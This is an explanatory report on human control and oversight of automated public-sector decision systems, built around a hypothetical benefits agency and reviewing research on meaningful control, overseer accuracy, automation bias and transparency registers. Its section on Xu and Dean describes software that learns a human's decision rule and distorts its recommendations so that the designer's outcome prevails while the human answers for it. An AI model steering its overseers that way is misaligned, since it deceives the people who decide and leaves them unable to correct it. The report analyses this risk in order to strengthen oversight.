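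The definition of a safe state causes another difficulty. ISO/IEC defines it as a state that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. Its example is a system that blocks a loan because it wrongly predicted a high risk of default. ISO/IEC says that this system failed to operate as specified, but that the failure does not mean it entered an unsafe state. The rejected applicant has still suffered an unwanted consequence, though ISO/IEC's position is reasonable if "safe" refers to the software, which the lender can still operate and correct. A benefits agency that adopted the definition would need to decide explicitly that wrongly suspending someone's benefits counts as an unwanted consequence, and to consult claimants about what else does.

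More fundamentally, the specification covers whether a controller can change the system's state, but not what reasons they should have for doing so. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes this as a general difference between two traditions. Classic control theory focuses on the causal relation between the controller and the system, whereas the philosophical theory of meaningful human control focuses on whether the system's behaviour varies with people's reasons and goals.

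### Meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* traces it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36 and notes that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the most developed philosophical account, which is meant to cover automated decision-making with machine learning as well as weapons. It sets out two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

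Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances and to the facts on which those reasons depend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies. It gave good results, but it relied on the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Testing for tracking therefore requires checking what the system would do if the relevant facts were different. The agency's software fails such a test when a duplicated wage entry raises the score from 0.31 to 0.74, because the claimant's real income is the same in both cases.

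Kozlovski (2025) explains in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* that the "system" in this theory includes the software and the people and institutions around it. A scoring model that penalises missed appointments may have no record that a claimant was in hospital. The agency as a whole can still track that reason if a caseworker reads the hospital's letter and lifts the suspension.

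Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, two things. The first is what the system can do and what effects its use may have. The second is that others may legitimately hold those effects against them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want someone who is able and motivated to prevent an accident, not just someone to blame after one.

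If a caseworker confirms all 1,000 suspensions within seconds and never opens a file, the office may still be fully controllable by ISO/IEC's two conditions, since the screen can show the file and the override button works. But it does badly on tracking, because the hospital letter makes no difference to the outcome when the software cannot use it and the caseworker does not read it.

An idle caseworker does not necessarily cause this failure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not require the system to track the operator's reasons, as long as it sufficiently tracks those of other relevant people, such as designers or legislators. If a law ends a child benefit on the child's eighteenth birthday and the software applies that rule to accurate dates of birth, the office may satisfy tracking even if nobody reviews the decisions. A risk score of 0.74 is much less likely to reflect what legislators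 wanted.

The office probably fails on tracing too. The provider's engineers may know that the model handles seasonal work poorly but assume that caseworkers catch the mistakes. The caseworker may accept responsibility for the suspensions but believe that the model is nearly always right. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers and military commanders. The people who understand the machine do not feel responsible for its use, and those who feel responsible overestimate it. The agency cannot close the gap by writing the caseworker's name on the form. Kozlovski makes this point about the self-driving Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian, in 2018. Naming the safety driver as responsible would not satisfy tracing unless the driver had suitable training and the system made it feasible to act.

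It can be hard to justify blaming a caseworker who follows an automated system's advice. Kozlovski discusses a thought experiment by Baum and colleagues in which Herbert, a human resources executive, rejects an applicant called April on the advice of an accredited hiring system. Herbert has good reason to trust the system and no access to its reasoning, but the system is biased against Black women. Baum and colleagues argue that Herbert is not directly blameworthy for the discrimination because he was in no position to know about it. Kozlovski adds that Herbert cannot properly answer for it either, and has become a messenger for the system.

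The caseworker's position is worse than Herbert's in one respect, because the caseworker could have opened the file and chose not to. But if a manager allows ten seconds per claim, the manager is surely partly responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare users to pilots, who should check beforehand whether their cockpit will let them do what they ought to do. They hold that designers have a duty to make such checks possible.

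The office could satisfy the tracing condition through the manager who chose the cut-off, if that manager understands the error rates and accepts responsibility for answering the complaints. The rubber-stamping caseworker would then contribute nothing, and the agency could remove the post without losing meaningful control. The theory therefore guarantees neither a careful human in every case nor a good system. An agency that deliberately suspends too many people can satisfy both conditions if its software does exactly what its managers intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept the same result for a commander who knowingly orders an unlawful attack.

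Kozlovski raises the separate problem that reasons do not always settle a choice. Holding back a doubtful payment may leave a family unable to pay rent, while releasing it may lose public money for good. Sometimes neither option is better, but the two are not exactly equal either. A system that tracked all the relevant reasons would still need some way to choose. A cut-off of 0.7 settles the choice for every claim, usually without anyone recording that there was a choice to make. Kozlovski leaves the solution to future research.

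### When the recommendation steers the human

The discussion so far has assumed that humans control the software. In *Decision-aid or Controller?*, Xu and Dean (2023) use a mathematical model to examine how far an algorithm can control a human's decision when it can only make recommendations and the human always has the final say.

Every recommendation and decision is a number from 0 to 1. Let x be everything that the algorithm uses about a person, and A(x) the part that the human takes into account. The ideal decision, from the point of view of whoever designed the algorithm, is f(x). The human receives a recommendation n and makes the decision g(n, A(x)). The algorithm has full control at x if there is some n between 0 and 1 for which

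g(n, A(x)) = f(x)

It has full control without qualification if this holds for every x. This holds if and only if the ideal decision lies within the range of decisions that the human would make under some recommendation. If the human's decisions cover the whole scale from 0 to 1 as the recommendation varies, the condition is met whatever the ideal decision is.

Xu and Dean give the example of a loan manager who underestimates high chances of repayment. The manager's rule is

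g(n) = √n / (√n + √(1 − n))

which amounts to taking the square root of the odds. Suppose that an applicant really has a 0.8 chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. If the algorithm reports 0.8, the manager treats the odds as 2 to 1 and decides as if the chance were 0.67. To produce a decision of 0.8, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, or about 0.94. The manager has the final say throughout and ends up exactly where the designer wanted.

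A system's designer cannot use recommendations to get an outcome that the human refuses to consider. Suppose the agency's caseworkers decide what share of a payment to withhold, and one of them will consider any share up to half for families with children, but nothing higher. Some recommendation will lead this caseworker to the designer's ideal share if it is 0.4, but none will if it is 0.8. A firm limit like this protects claimants even when the software has learned the caseworker's habits.

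The software may learn them quickly. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, if the mathematical form of the human's decision rule is known, an algorithm can work out the rest from past cases, even if it gave only honest recommendations in them. For the type of rule in the loan example, it essentially needs enough variety in the cases and two people who look the same to the human but received different recommendations.

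A human who realises what is happening can respond. Suppose a judge wants to be more lenient towards some defendants than the designer does, and doubles the odds in their favour. For a defendant with even odds, an unadjusted report of 0.5 leads to a decision of 0.67. The algorithm compensates by reporting 0.33, to bring the decision back to 0.5. The judge notices and multiplies the odds by four, and the algorithm reports 0.2. As this continues, the reports for almost all defendants fall towards zero and become useless to the judge. If both sides instead adjust at the same time, Xu and Dean find that the algorithm ends up reporting only broad bands, such as low, medium or high. The more the two sides disagree, the less informative the reports can be, and in the extreme case everybody receives the same recommendation.

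The model gives the algorithm a considerable advantage by assuming that it knows the ideal decision without error and that the human has no information the algorithm lacks. A caseworker who has spoken to the claimant is in a stronger position than the human in the model. Xu and Dean also leave open how a human would detect the steering. They present their results as limits on what is possible and do not claim that any lender or court uses such software.

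Still, the model shows a weakness in relying on a human to make the final decision. Xu and Dean warn of "accountability laundering", in which designers achieve their goals while the human decision-maker answers for the results. A caseworker who rubber-stamps every recommendation is the easiest to steer, because the designer can determine their decision without distorting the score.

An auditor could look for distortion by comparing recommendations with outcomes. If a lender's software reports a 94% chance of repayment for a group of applicants and only 80% of them repay, the software is either inaccurate or adjusting its figures. A log of both the model's original estimate and the number shown on the screen would help the auditor tell which.

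### What stands in the way of a change

The agency may know what it wants to change but be unable to change it, because its contract can reserve the cut-off or the model to the provider's engineers, or make every alteration a paid request. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Mateen, 2026) therefore includes, among the requirements that public bodies should consider when they buy a system, methods for overriding, suspending and disabling automated recommendations, and the points at which a human must confirm or authorise a decision. The agency might add the right to move the cut-off without the provider, a deadline for correcting faults and the right to return to an earlier version. It will find these easier to obtain before it signs the contract, while the provider still wants the sale.

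A system can also change without the agency deciding to change it. Mateen names learning, model updates, and data drift as causes. Suppose the provider installs an update that raises most scores slightly. The cut-off is still 0.7, but the software now suspends 1,300 claims instead of 1,000. The update can also reverse the agency's corrections if the software rescores every claim and ignores earlier overrides.

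The agency can protect itself from a provider's updates by running the old and new versions on the same past claims before installing each update. This is harder with a model that learns continuously from new cases, because there may be no distinct new version to test. ISO/IEC has separate controllability requirements for continuous learning systems, and a 2018 ruling by France's Constitutional Council restricts public bodies' use of algorithms that revise their own rules.

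Other systems may act on a decision before anyone changes it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) distinguishes between a recommendation, a decision and its execution, and describes how a failure at one layer can cascade through the others. At the benefits agency, a suspension on Monday might lead the housing office's software to stop a rent subsidy on Wednesday and the tax office's to open an inquiry on Thursday. The caseworker's override on Friday would restore the benefit, but it wouldn't restart the rent subsidy or close the inquiry. If next year's training data also records the suspension as fraud, the error will help shape the next model.

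Darapaneni and colleagues propose an auditable chain of records from the source data to the final effect, with an entry for each handoff between software agents. If the agency kept a similar record for each office that received the suspension, it could send the correction to the same offices. Those offices would still have to act on it, and some effects are permanent. ISO/IEC warns that some side effects of changing a system's state cannot be reversed and advises particular care in fields such as manufacturing, but the warning applies at least as much when a claimant has already lost a home.

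Software becomes harder to withdraw the longer an organisation relies on it. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) describes how governments that cut their human administrative capacity gradually lose the ability to curtail a system easily, even when it performs poorly or the public opposes it. The paper calls this a possible failure through success, because the savings that justify the software also make it hard to remove. The EU's AI Act requires that overseers be able to stop a high-risk system, but the agency also needs its three caseworkers, or people it can train in time, to take over the claims. It could keep some of that capacity by having staff decide a random 500 claims a year without seeing the score. This would take about 250 hours, and auditors could compare the results with the software's.

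## Whether human overseers correct the system's errors

An overseer who can override a system can still make its decisions worse. Suppose the benefits agency's software decides 90% of its 10,000 claims correctly, and a caseworker reviews every decision, reversing 40% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. The caseworker therefore corrects 400 of the 1,000 wrong decisions but reverses 450 of the 9,000 right ones, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

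### The break-even point

For a yes-or-no decision, let a be the probability that the system is right, h the share of its wrong outputs that the overseer reverses, and f the share of its right outputs that the overseer reverses. Reversing a wrong output makes it right and reversing a right one makes it wrong, so the accuracy of the final decisions is

a + (1 − a)h − af

The overseer helps if the corrections outnumber the new errors, which means that (1 − a)h > af. Dividing both sides by (1 − a)f gives

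h / f > a / (1 − a)

With a = 0.9, the overseer has to be more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong decision as a right one, and the caseworker above is only eight times as likely. The same caseworker would improve on software that was right 85% of the time, because the ratio would only have to exceed about 5.7. With software that was right 99% of the time, the ratio would have to exceed 99, and the caseworker would lower accuracy to about 94.5%. An agency that buys a better model can therefore turn useful oversight into harmful oversight.

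Equivalently, oversight raises accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right. An auditor can check this with a random sample of overridden files, without estimating a, h or f, as long as they can establish the right decision in each file.

It also matters which decisions the caseworker reviews. Suppose they review only the 1,000 suspensions, of which 200 are wrong. The software is right in 80% of these cases, so to reduce errors overall, the caseworker only has to reverse wrong decisions at more than four times the rate of right ones. If they again reverse 40% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones, they lift 80 suspensions correctly and 40 by mistake.

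The formula counts all errors as equally bad, but the agency may not want to. If leaving a wrongful suspension in place is k times as bad as lifting a justified one, the condition for reviewing suspensions becomes k(1 − a)h > af, and somebody has to choose k. With k = 3 and a = 0.8, the overseer reduces harm if h is more than a third larger than f. An overseer can thus reduce harm even while lowering accuracy.

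### What oversight policies assume

Lawmakers in many countries rely on human overseers to correct more errors than they introduce. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 policies, including laws, proposals and guidance documents, that call for a human to judge individual algorithmic decisions. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green found no policy that required an agency to test beforehand how well people work with the algorithm.

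Green concludes that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what these policies require. The restrictions on "solely" automated decisions are the easiest to criticise, because an agency can avoid them by adding a person who approves everything. They also don't cover many of the controversial systems, which already leave the final decision to a human.

Overseers with discretion have made errors in both directions. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. US judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. In the formula, the police had a low h and the judges a high f.

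The policies that demand "meaningful" oversight suggest that an overseer should be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all the relevant information. Judges can already disagree with the algorithm. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which seeing how a model worked made people worse at noticing its mistakes. Training and explicit instructions to verify the output do not eliminate over-reliance.

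An algorithm can also change what overseers consider a good decision. Judges, law students and laypeople in experiments that simulated bail and sentencing decisions gave more weight to risk, relative to other considerations, when they saw a risk assessment. A caseworker who sees a fraud score might likewise start to think of every claim as a question of fraud and pay less attention to hardship. Neither h nor f would show this change, because both take the right decision as given.

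Much of this evidence comes from US criminal justice and from prediction experiments, so it may not apply directly to a benefits office. The details of individual experiments help show which findings do apply.

### Experiments with overseers

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other information shows it to be wrong. Under the EU's AI Act, overseers should be aware of it. It can lead to errors of omission, where a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a false alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, leads people to reject good advice, often after they have seen the algorithm make a mistake. Automation bias lowers h and algorithm aversion raises f, and both can occur in the same office.

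*Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports a 2021 experiment with 292 people, most of them students at ETH Zurich. They predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American school students in a maths test from nine facts about each student. Participants could choose a recommendation from a statistical model or from another person, and knew that both were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The recommendation counted as the prediction for 108 participants, while the other 184 could adjust it first.

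Letting participants adjust the model's recommendations made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants changed 63% of the recommendations. However, they changed the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, less often than the rest (60% against 64%) and by less (9.6 percentiles against 11.3). The option to adjust also led participants to choose the model more often (73% of the time against 66%) and made them more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100 against 41).

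Participants failed to catch the largest errors, but the task made those errors hard to catch. Participants had the same nine facts as the model and got no feedback. Nobody who read only the profile could have known that a student did far better than those facts suggested. Sele and Chugunova acknowledge that monitors with more expertise or information might do better.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) tested automation bias in three experiments in the Netherlands. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some participants believed that the prediction came from an algorithm, others that it came from a human expert. About 12% of each group followed it, so participants did not defer to the algorithm more than to the expert. Most trusted the contrary evidence over either prediction.

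The second experiment, with 904 participants, also varied the teachers' ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call this selective adherence. It did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. That experiment took place shortly after a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in Dutch childcare benefits. The researchers suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination, in which case the effect might return as memories of the scandal fade.

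Because of selective adherence, a single h for a whole office can hide differences in how often errors are corrected for different groups. Suppose the agency's software makes 500 wrong decisions about native-born claimants and 500 about immigrants. A caseworker who corrects half of the errors about native-born claimants and a fifth of those about immigrants has an h of 35%, but makes an even-handed system discriminatory.

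The European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied discrimination in hiring and lending in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers and play a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay, then used the results to train models that recommended whom to hire or lend to. In 2023 they asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to choose between the applicants in each of 12 pairs. Of these professionals, 460 had no advice, 474 had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and 477 had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Those who received advice knew which kind of model it came from.

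The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases whether or not the model was biased, according to a conference summary by Gaudeul and colleagues. With two applicants to choose from, someone choosing at random would agree with the model about half the time, so the professionals were far from obeying it blindly. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2024) said they largely ignored the advice. Even so, their oversight did not prevent discrimination by the generic model. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues found that overseers overrode the fair model's suggestions to suit such preferences. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is insufficient to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

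The timing of the system's assessment also seems to matter. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked laypeople in Spain to judge defendants from witness testimony with the help of a fictitious AI system. In the first of two experiments, 150 participants each judged three cases, and the system's assessment contradicted the testimony in the last one. The incorrect assessment made participants less accurate, particularly if they saw it before giving their own judgement.

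The researchers modelled the task on RisCanvi, a tool that assesses the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. The tool gives its assessment first, and an official confirms or changes it. Officials change only 3.2% of the assessments, although only about 18% of the prisoners rated as high-risk reoffend. Even if every change were right, officials could improve the accuracy of the assessments by at most 3.2 percentage points. The system does not display the 18% figure, so officials may not know how poorly the high-risk rating predicts reoffending.

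### Child welfare workers who caught faulty scores

The best evidence in favour of overseers comes from a technical fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers at the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child will be removed from home is high enough, the tool flags the report for a mandatory investigation, which the worker can skip only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the tool had miscalculated some of its inputs, so some of the scores shown to workers were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and examined what workers had done with 11,802 reports.

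Workers declined to investigate 34% of all the reports that the tool flagged and 43% of those it flagged by mistake, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval.

Workers were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. After these investigations, the county provided services in more than half of the cases scored too low but only 15% of the rest, which supports the workers' decisions. For reports that should have carried a mandatory flag, the displayed score hardly affected workers' decisions, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

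The workers also took the tool into account. After its introduction, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved a mandatory flag, up from 58%, while the share of all reports they investigated stayed at around 45%.

These results are encouraging mainly for children whose risk the tool underestimated. A family that the tool flagged by mistake still had a 57% chance of being investigated. The figures also do not provide values for h and f, because a correct score does not always imply a correct decision. Workers are also supposed to consider the call itself and any recent investigations, so they may have been right to override some of the correct flags.

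### What might explain the difference

The call workers had information that the faulty scores did not reflect. They could hear the caller and look up the family's history in the county's records, which still had the correct values for the inputs that the tool had miscalculated. The students in Zurich had only the information given to the model. When the benefits agency's software counts a month's wages twice, a caseworker who can see the claimant's payslips is in a similar position to the call workers.

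The studies also measured different skills. In Allegheny County, workers had to notice that a tool was malfunctioning. In Zurich, participants had to improve on the predictions of a model that was working normally. That is harder, since organisations usually adopt such models because they predict better than people do. A caseworker could be good at finding duplicate wages but poor at guessing which seasonal workers are committing fraud. It would then make sense to ask the caseworker to check the inputs but not to second-guess the prediction.

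Experience probably also helped. The call workers had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether workers who started later would perform as well. They also wonder about the tool's lack of explanations. It displayed only a score, which may have encouraged workers to look at the original records. A summary of the inputs might have revealed the fault, or it might have led workers to think they no longer needed to look.

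The study is retrospective, so it cannot separate these causes. The experiments can vary one factor at a time, but people may behave differently when their answers don't affect a real child or claimant.

Most of this evidence describes an earlier generation of software. All of these studies used scores or short recommendations, and none tested a language model that writes a fluent justification for whatever it recommends. The Parliament Magazine's opinion article *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* counts the factual errors that millions of people spotted in ChatGPT's answers as a success for human oversight. But h depends on both how many errors people spotted and how many they missed, and nobody knows the second number.

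Newer research has been slow to fill the gap. Kaya and Bogers (2026) compare the fairness of hiring decisions made by humans, by AI and by humans with AI support, and describe such comparisons as scarce. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) looks at software developers who supervise AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step tasks. It finds that most work on oversight is either conceptual or based on artificial tasks in which people verify outputs, and that this has disconnected research from practice. A caseworker who supervises an agent may have to check a whole chain of searches and actions, so a formula for single yes-or-no decisions describes only a small part of the job.

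### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that help to sort out these results. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if they have all of the following:

- **Causal power:** they can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives them only a "pseudo-option".
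- **Epistemic access:** they know enough about the situation, including what the risk is and which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can choose a course of action and carry it through, which is difficult for someone who is exhausted or whose job is too dull to hold their attention.
- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, while taking other people's interests into account.

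The first three conditions together make the overseer morally responsible, so Sterz and colleagues summarise effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. The conditions come in degrees, and how much of each is enough depends on the setting. The researchers leave that question open, so their account can be used to identify what an office lacks but not to certify that it has enough of each condition.

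The table applies the conditions to four groups of overseers. The judgements are rough because none of the studies was designed to measure the conditions.

| Overseers | Causal power | Epistemic access | Self-control | Fitting intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in Zurich (Sele and Chugunova) | Strong: free to adjust any prediction | Weak: no more information than the model, and no feedback | No obvious problem | Strong: paid for accuracy |
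| Hiring and lending professionals (Gaudeul and colleagues) | Strong: free to choose either applicant | Fairly strong: knew whether the model used gender and nationality | No obvious problem | Weak: many had preferences of their own, and their pay depended on applicants' performance |
| Officials using RisCanvi (Agudo and colleagues) | Present: can change the assessment | Weak: the tool's assessment comes first, without its error rate | Unclear | Unclear |
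| Call workers in Allegheny County (De-Arteaga and colleagues) | Partial: some overrides need approval | Strong: access to the call and original records | Probably strong: time to look at the records | Probably strong: trained for the job |

The failures have different causes and need different remedies. More information might have helped the participants in Zurich, but it would probably have done little for the professionals in Italy and Germany, who knew that the generic model used gender and nationality. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness if the two conflicted. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict. An HR manager who has to find the best candidates and also prevent unfair treatment may have to choose between the two tasks, and the company usually rewards the first. Giving the second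 task to someone else would remove the conflict, but the company would have to pay another salary.

The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. Without it, an overseer who is willing to override may not know whether a doubtful case is theirs to decide.

An agency can improve epistemic access by having caseworkers reach their own view before they see the score. Sterz and colleagues explain that a score acts as an anchor, drawing people's attention to evidence that fits it. In a study that Agudo and colleagues describe, people predicted whether defendants would miss court or be arrested before trial, and they were most accurate when they made a judgement both before and after seeing the algorithm's. But people like such systems less, and the work takes longer. If the agency cannot spare the 500 hours needed to read all 1,000 suspended claims this way,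 it could start with the 400 that score between 0.7 and 0.8, provided it thinks mistakes are most common just above the cut-off.

Automation bias mostly affects epistemic access, but Sterz and colleagues point out that it can also erode self-control and intentions. When a system works reliably, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere. If nothing goes wrong for a while, they learn to be careless. Practising on files with known errors can help an agency's caseworkers recognise such errors later.

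Time pressure and accountability requirements can each keep overseers from correcting errors. A caseworker with ten seconds per claim lacks epistemic access, however good the file is. Having to explain a decision can make overseers more attentive, but if they have to write a report only when they override the software, they may let a doubtful suspension stand. The agency could avoid this by asking for a short reason for every decision.

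### Individual or institutional oversight

Green doubts that better conditions can fully solve the problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions, a harder task than making their own. Policies are also meant to provide both the consistency of rules and the flexibility of discretion, but don't specify which takes priority.

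Green's other objection is that promising human oversight makes a poor algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the people who chose it to the people who operate it. After facial recognition led to the wrongful arrest of a Black man in Detroit, the city's police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. In *Loomis*, a 2016 case, Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a reoffending score in sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld the sentence partly because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is pointless unless it is allowed to change decisions, in which case it has to be good enough to do so.

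Green therefore proposes "institutional oversight", which has two stages. In the first, an agency must justify in writing why it wants to use an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited, and Green gives police facial recognition as an example. For the others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, given the stakes. A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little discretion. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, humans should decide alone. In the mixed cases, humans would decide by default and use the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it helped them.

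The agency would also have to show that its overseers can do their job. Green suggests experiments with laypeople first, because they are quick and cheap, and then with the practitioners who would use the system. Monitoring would continue after launch. In the second stage, the agency would publish its justification, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use without the city council's approval.

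Walter (2023) similarly argued in a policy brief that organisations should use human monitors only in cases where they have proved effective. The Parliament Magazine article calls for mandatory tests and reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

If the benefits agency tested caseworkers on 100 files and half of them contained errors, the caseworkers would soon expect errors and look harder than usual. The resulting h would overstate how often they catch errors in an office where one decision in ten is wrong. The agency would do better to slip files with known answers into the normal queue, with errors at a realistic rate. If one test file in ten contained an error, the agency would need about 1,000 test files to observe 100 wrong decisions, which is a serious expense for a small agency.

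The strongest argument for keeping individual overseers is that advance approval cannot catch every problem that arises later. Allegheny County's tool went wrong in use, so families would have received faulty scores even if a council had approved a sound model. Monitoring might eventually have revealed the fault, but the call workers could notice something odd about a particular family on the day of the call. Similarly, however thoroughly the benefits agency tests its software beforehand, the software won't detect that a claimant missed an appointment because they were in hospital. If wrongful suspensions are much worse than wrongful payments, a caseworker who catches some of them may be worth having even if overall accuracy drops a little.

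Many of the poor results in experiments come from conditions that an organisation can change, so the results do not defeat this argument. An organisation can also send overseers the cases where they are most likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software proposes a set of possible answers very likely to include the right one. If the set has only one answer, the software decides. Otherwise, a human chooses from the set. This made the combined decisions more accurate for certain tasks.

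Green does not want to abolish overseers, and accepts that some improvement is likely. But even perfect overseers could not justify a system that should not exist, and their success would make it harder to object to the system. This is a good reason to decide whether to use the software before deciding how to oversee it, but a weaker reason to do without the caseworker once the software is running.

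## What the public can find out about a system

Green's proposal to have the public approve an agency's software before launch assumes that people know the software exists. But BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity* (2021), a study commissioned by the UK government, found that members of the public had almost no idea that public bodies used algorithms, apart from a few who remembered the one that helped set school exam grades in 2020.

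An organisation can publish a lot about a system without discussing individual cases. The table lists the main items, using the hypothetical benefits agency as an example.

| What the agency publishes | What a claimant can do with it | When a specialist has to help |
|---|---|---|
| That the system exists | Ask whether it scored their claim | To find systems that the agency has not announced |
| Its purpose | Object to the aim, such as scoring everyone for fraud | To judge whether the law permits that aim |
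| Its data | Notice a source that is wrong about them | To tell whether a postcode stands in for ethnicity |
| Its rules or source code | Follow a rule in plain words | Nearly always, if the agency publishes only code |
| Its performance | Compare plain counts of errors | To notice a missing error rate or a missing group |
| The human role | Ask the caseworker to look again | To find out whether caseworkers ever change anything |
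| The route of complaint | Complain | To take the complaint to court |

Performance figures can mislead even a careful reader. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to flag possibly fraudulent requests for advances, which are early payments of the benefit Universal Credit. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, reports that the model is about three times as effective at identifying fraud risk as a random sample. The record does not give the fraud rate in the random sample, which a journalist would know to ask for. If 2% of randomly chosen requests are fraudulent, about 6% of the flagged requests are. If the random rate is 20%, about 60% of the flagged requests are fraudulent.

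Campaigners fight over source code more than anything else, but few people can read it. Non-experts can often recognise a bad result, however. Government Digital Service's *Opening up our code and logic for algorithmic decision making* (2022) describes how the team behind GOV.UK, the British government's website, was opening up the software that suggests related pages. A reader commented that some of the automatic links on pages their team managed were unrelated to the content, and that the team could not change them. The reader needed someone to contact more than they needed the code, and a member of staff replied with an explanation of how to get the links replaced.

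### What citizens asked to see

BritainThinks recruited 36 people for three phases of online tasks and video discussions in April and May 2021, and 32 completed the research. The participants considered algorithms in parking, recruitment and policing, and helped design sample notices for each. The sample was diverse but not representative, and BritainThinks warns against generalising from it.

Participants wanted all the information to be available, but did not expect to read it unless something went wrong for them. They sorted it into two tiers. The first should go directly to affected people, at least where the stakes are high. It describes the algorithm and its purpose, and explains how to find out more or ask a question. The second should be available on demand and covers data privacy, data sets, human oversight, risks, impact, commercial information and technical details, in that order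 of importance.

They also expected journalists and researchers to examine the details for them, which is sensible as long as someone does. BritainThinks doubted that a website alone would much improve public knowledge or trust, because few people would know to look for it. It thought letters and signs were more likely to have an effect.

### The British and Dutch registers

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a template for describing a tool, and completed records are published on a public website. The government made it mandatory for departments in February 2024. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) also applies the duty to arm's-length bodies that serve or regularly deal with the public. From the pilot stage onwards, both must publish a record for any tool that interacts directly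 with people or significantly influences decisions affecting the public, even if it only produces a score that helps an official decide.

The template follows the two-tier idea. The first tier gives a short plain-language description and a contact. The second, for experts, covers the owner, any supplier, the reason for the tool, alternatives, human review, appeals, the model, its data and performance, and the risks.

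The register grew slowly at first and then quickly. It held 59 records in May 2025, according to the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025), and 125 by April 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. In November 2026 the GOV.UK page *Document type* listed 155. Journalists use the records to report on government systems. For example, PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) used a new record to report on software that scans two million messages a month from benefit claimants for signs that someone may be at risk.

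DWP was one of the slower departments. In January 2025 someone asked it for a list of the AI tools it planned to register. DWP refused, saying it would publish the information when it chose to, once it was sure the records were clear and not misleading. In September the information commissioner rejected this argument in ICO's *Decision notice* (2025), because the request was only for names, some of the tools were already in use or close to being put out to tender, and DWP had no date for publication. The commissioner gave DWP 30 days to release the names it had not already published. The record for the Advances model appeared on 16 December 2025, 22 months after the standard became mandatory.

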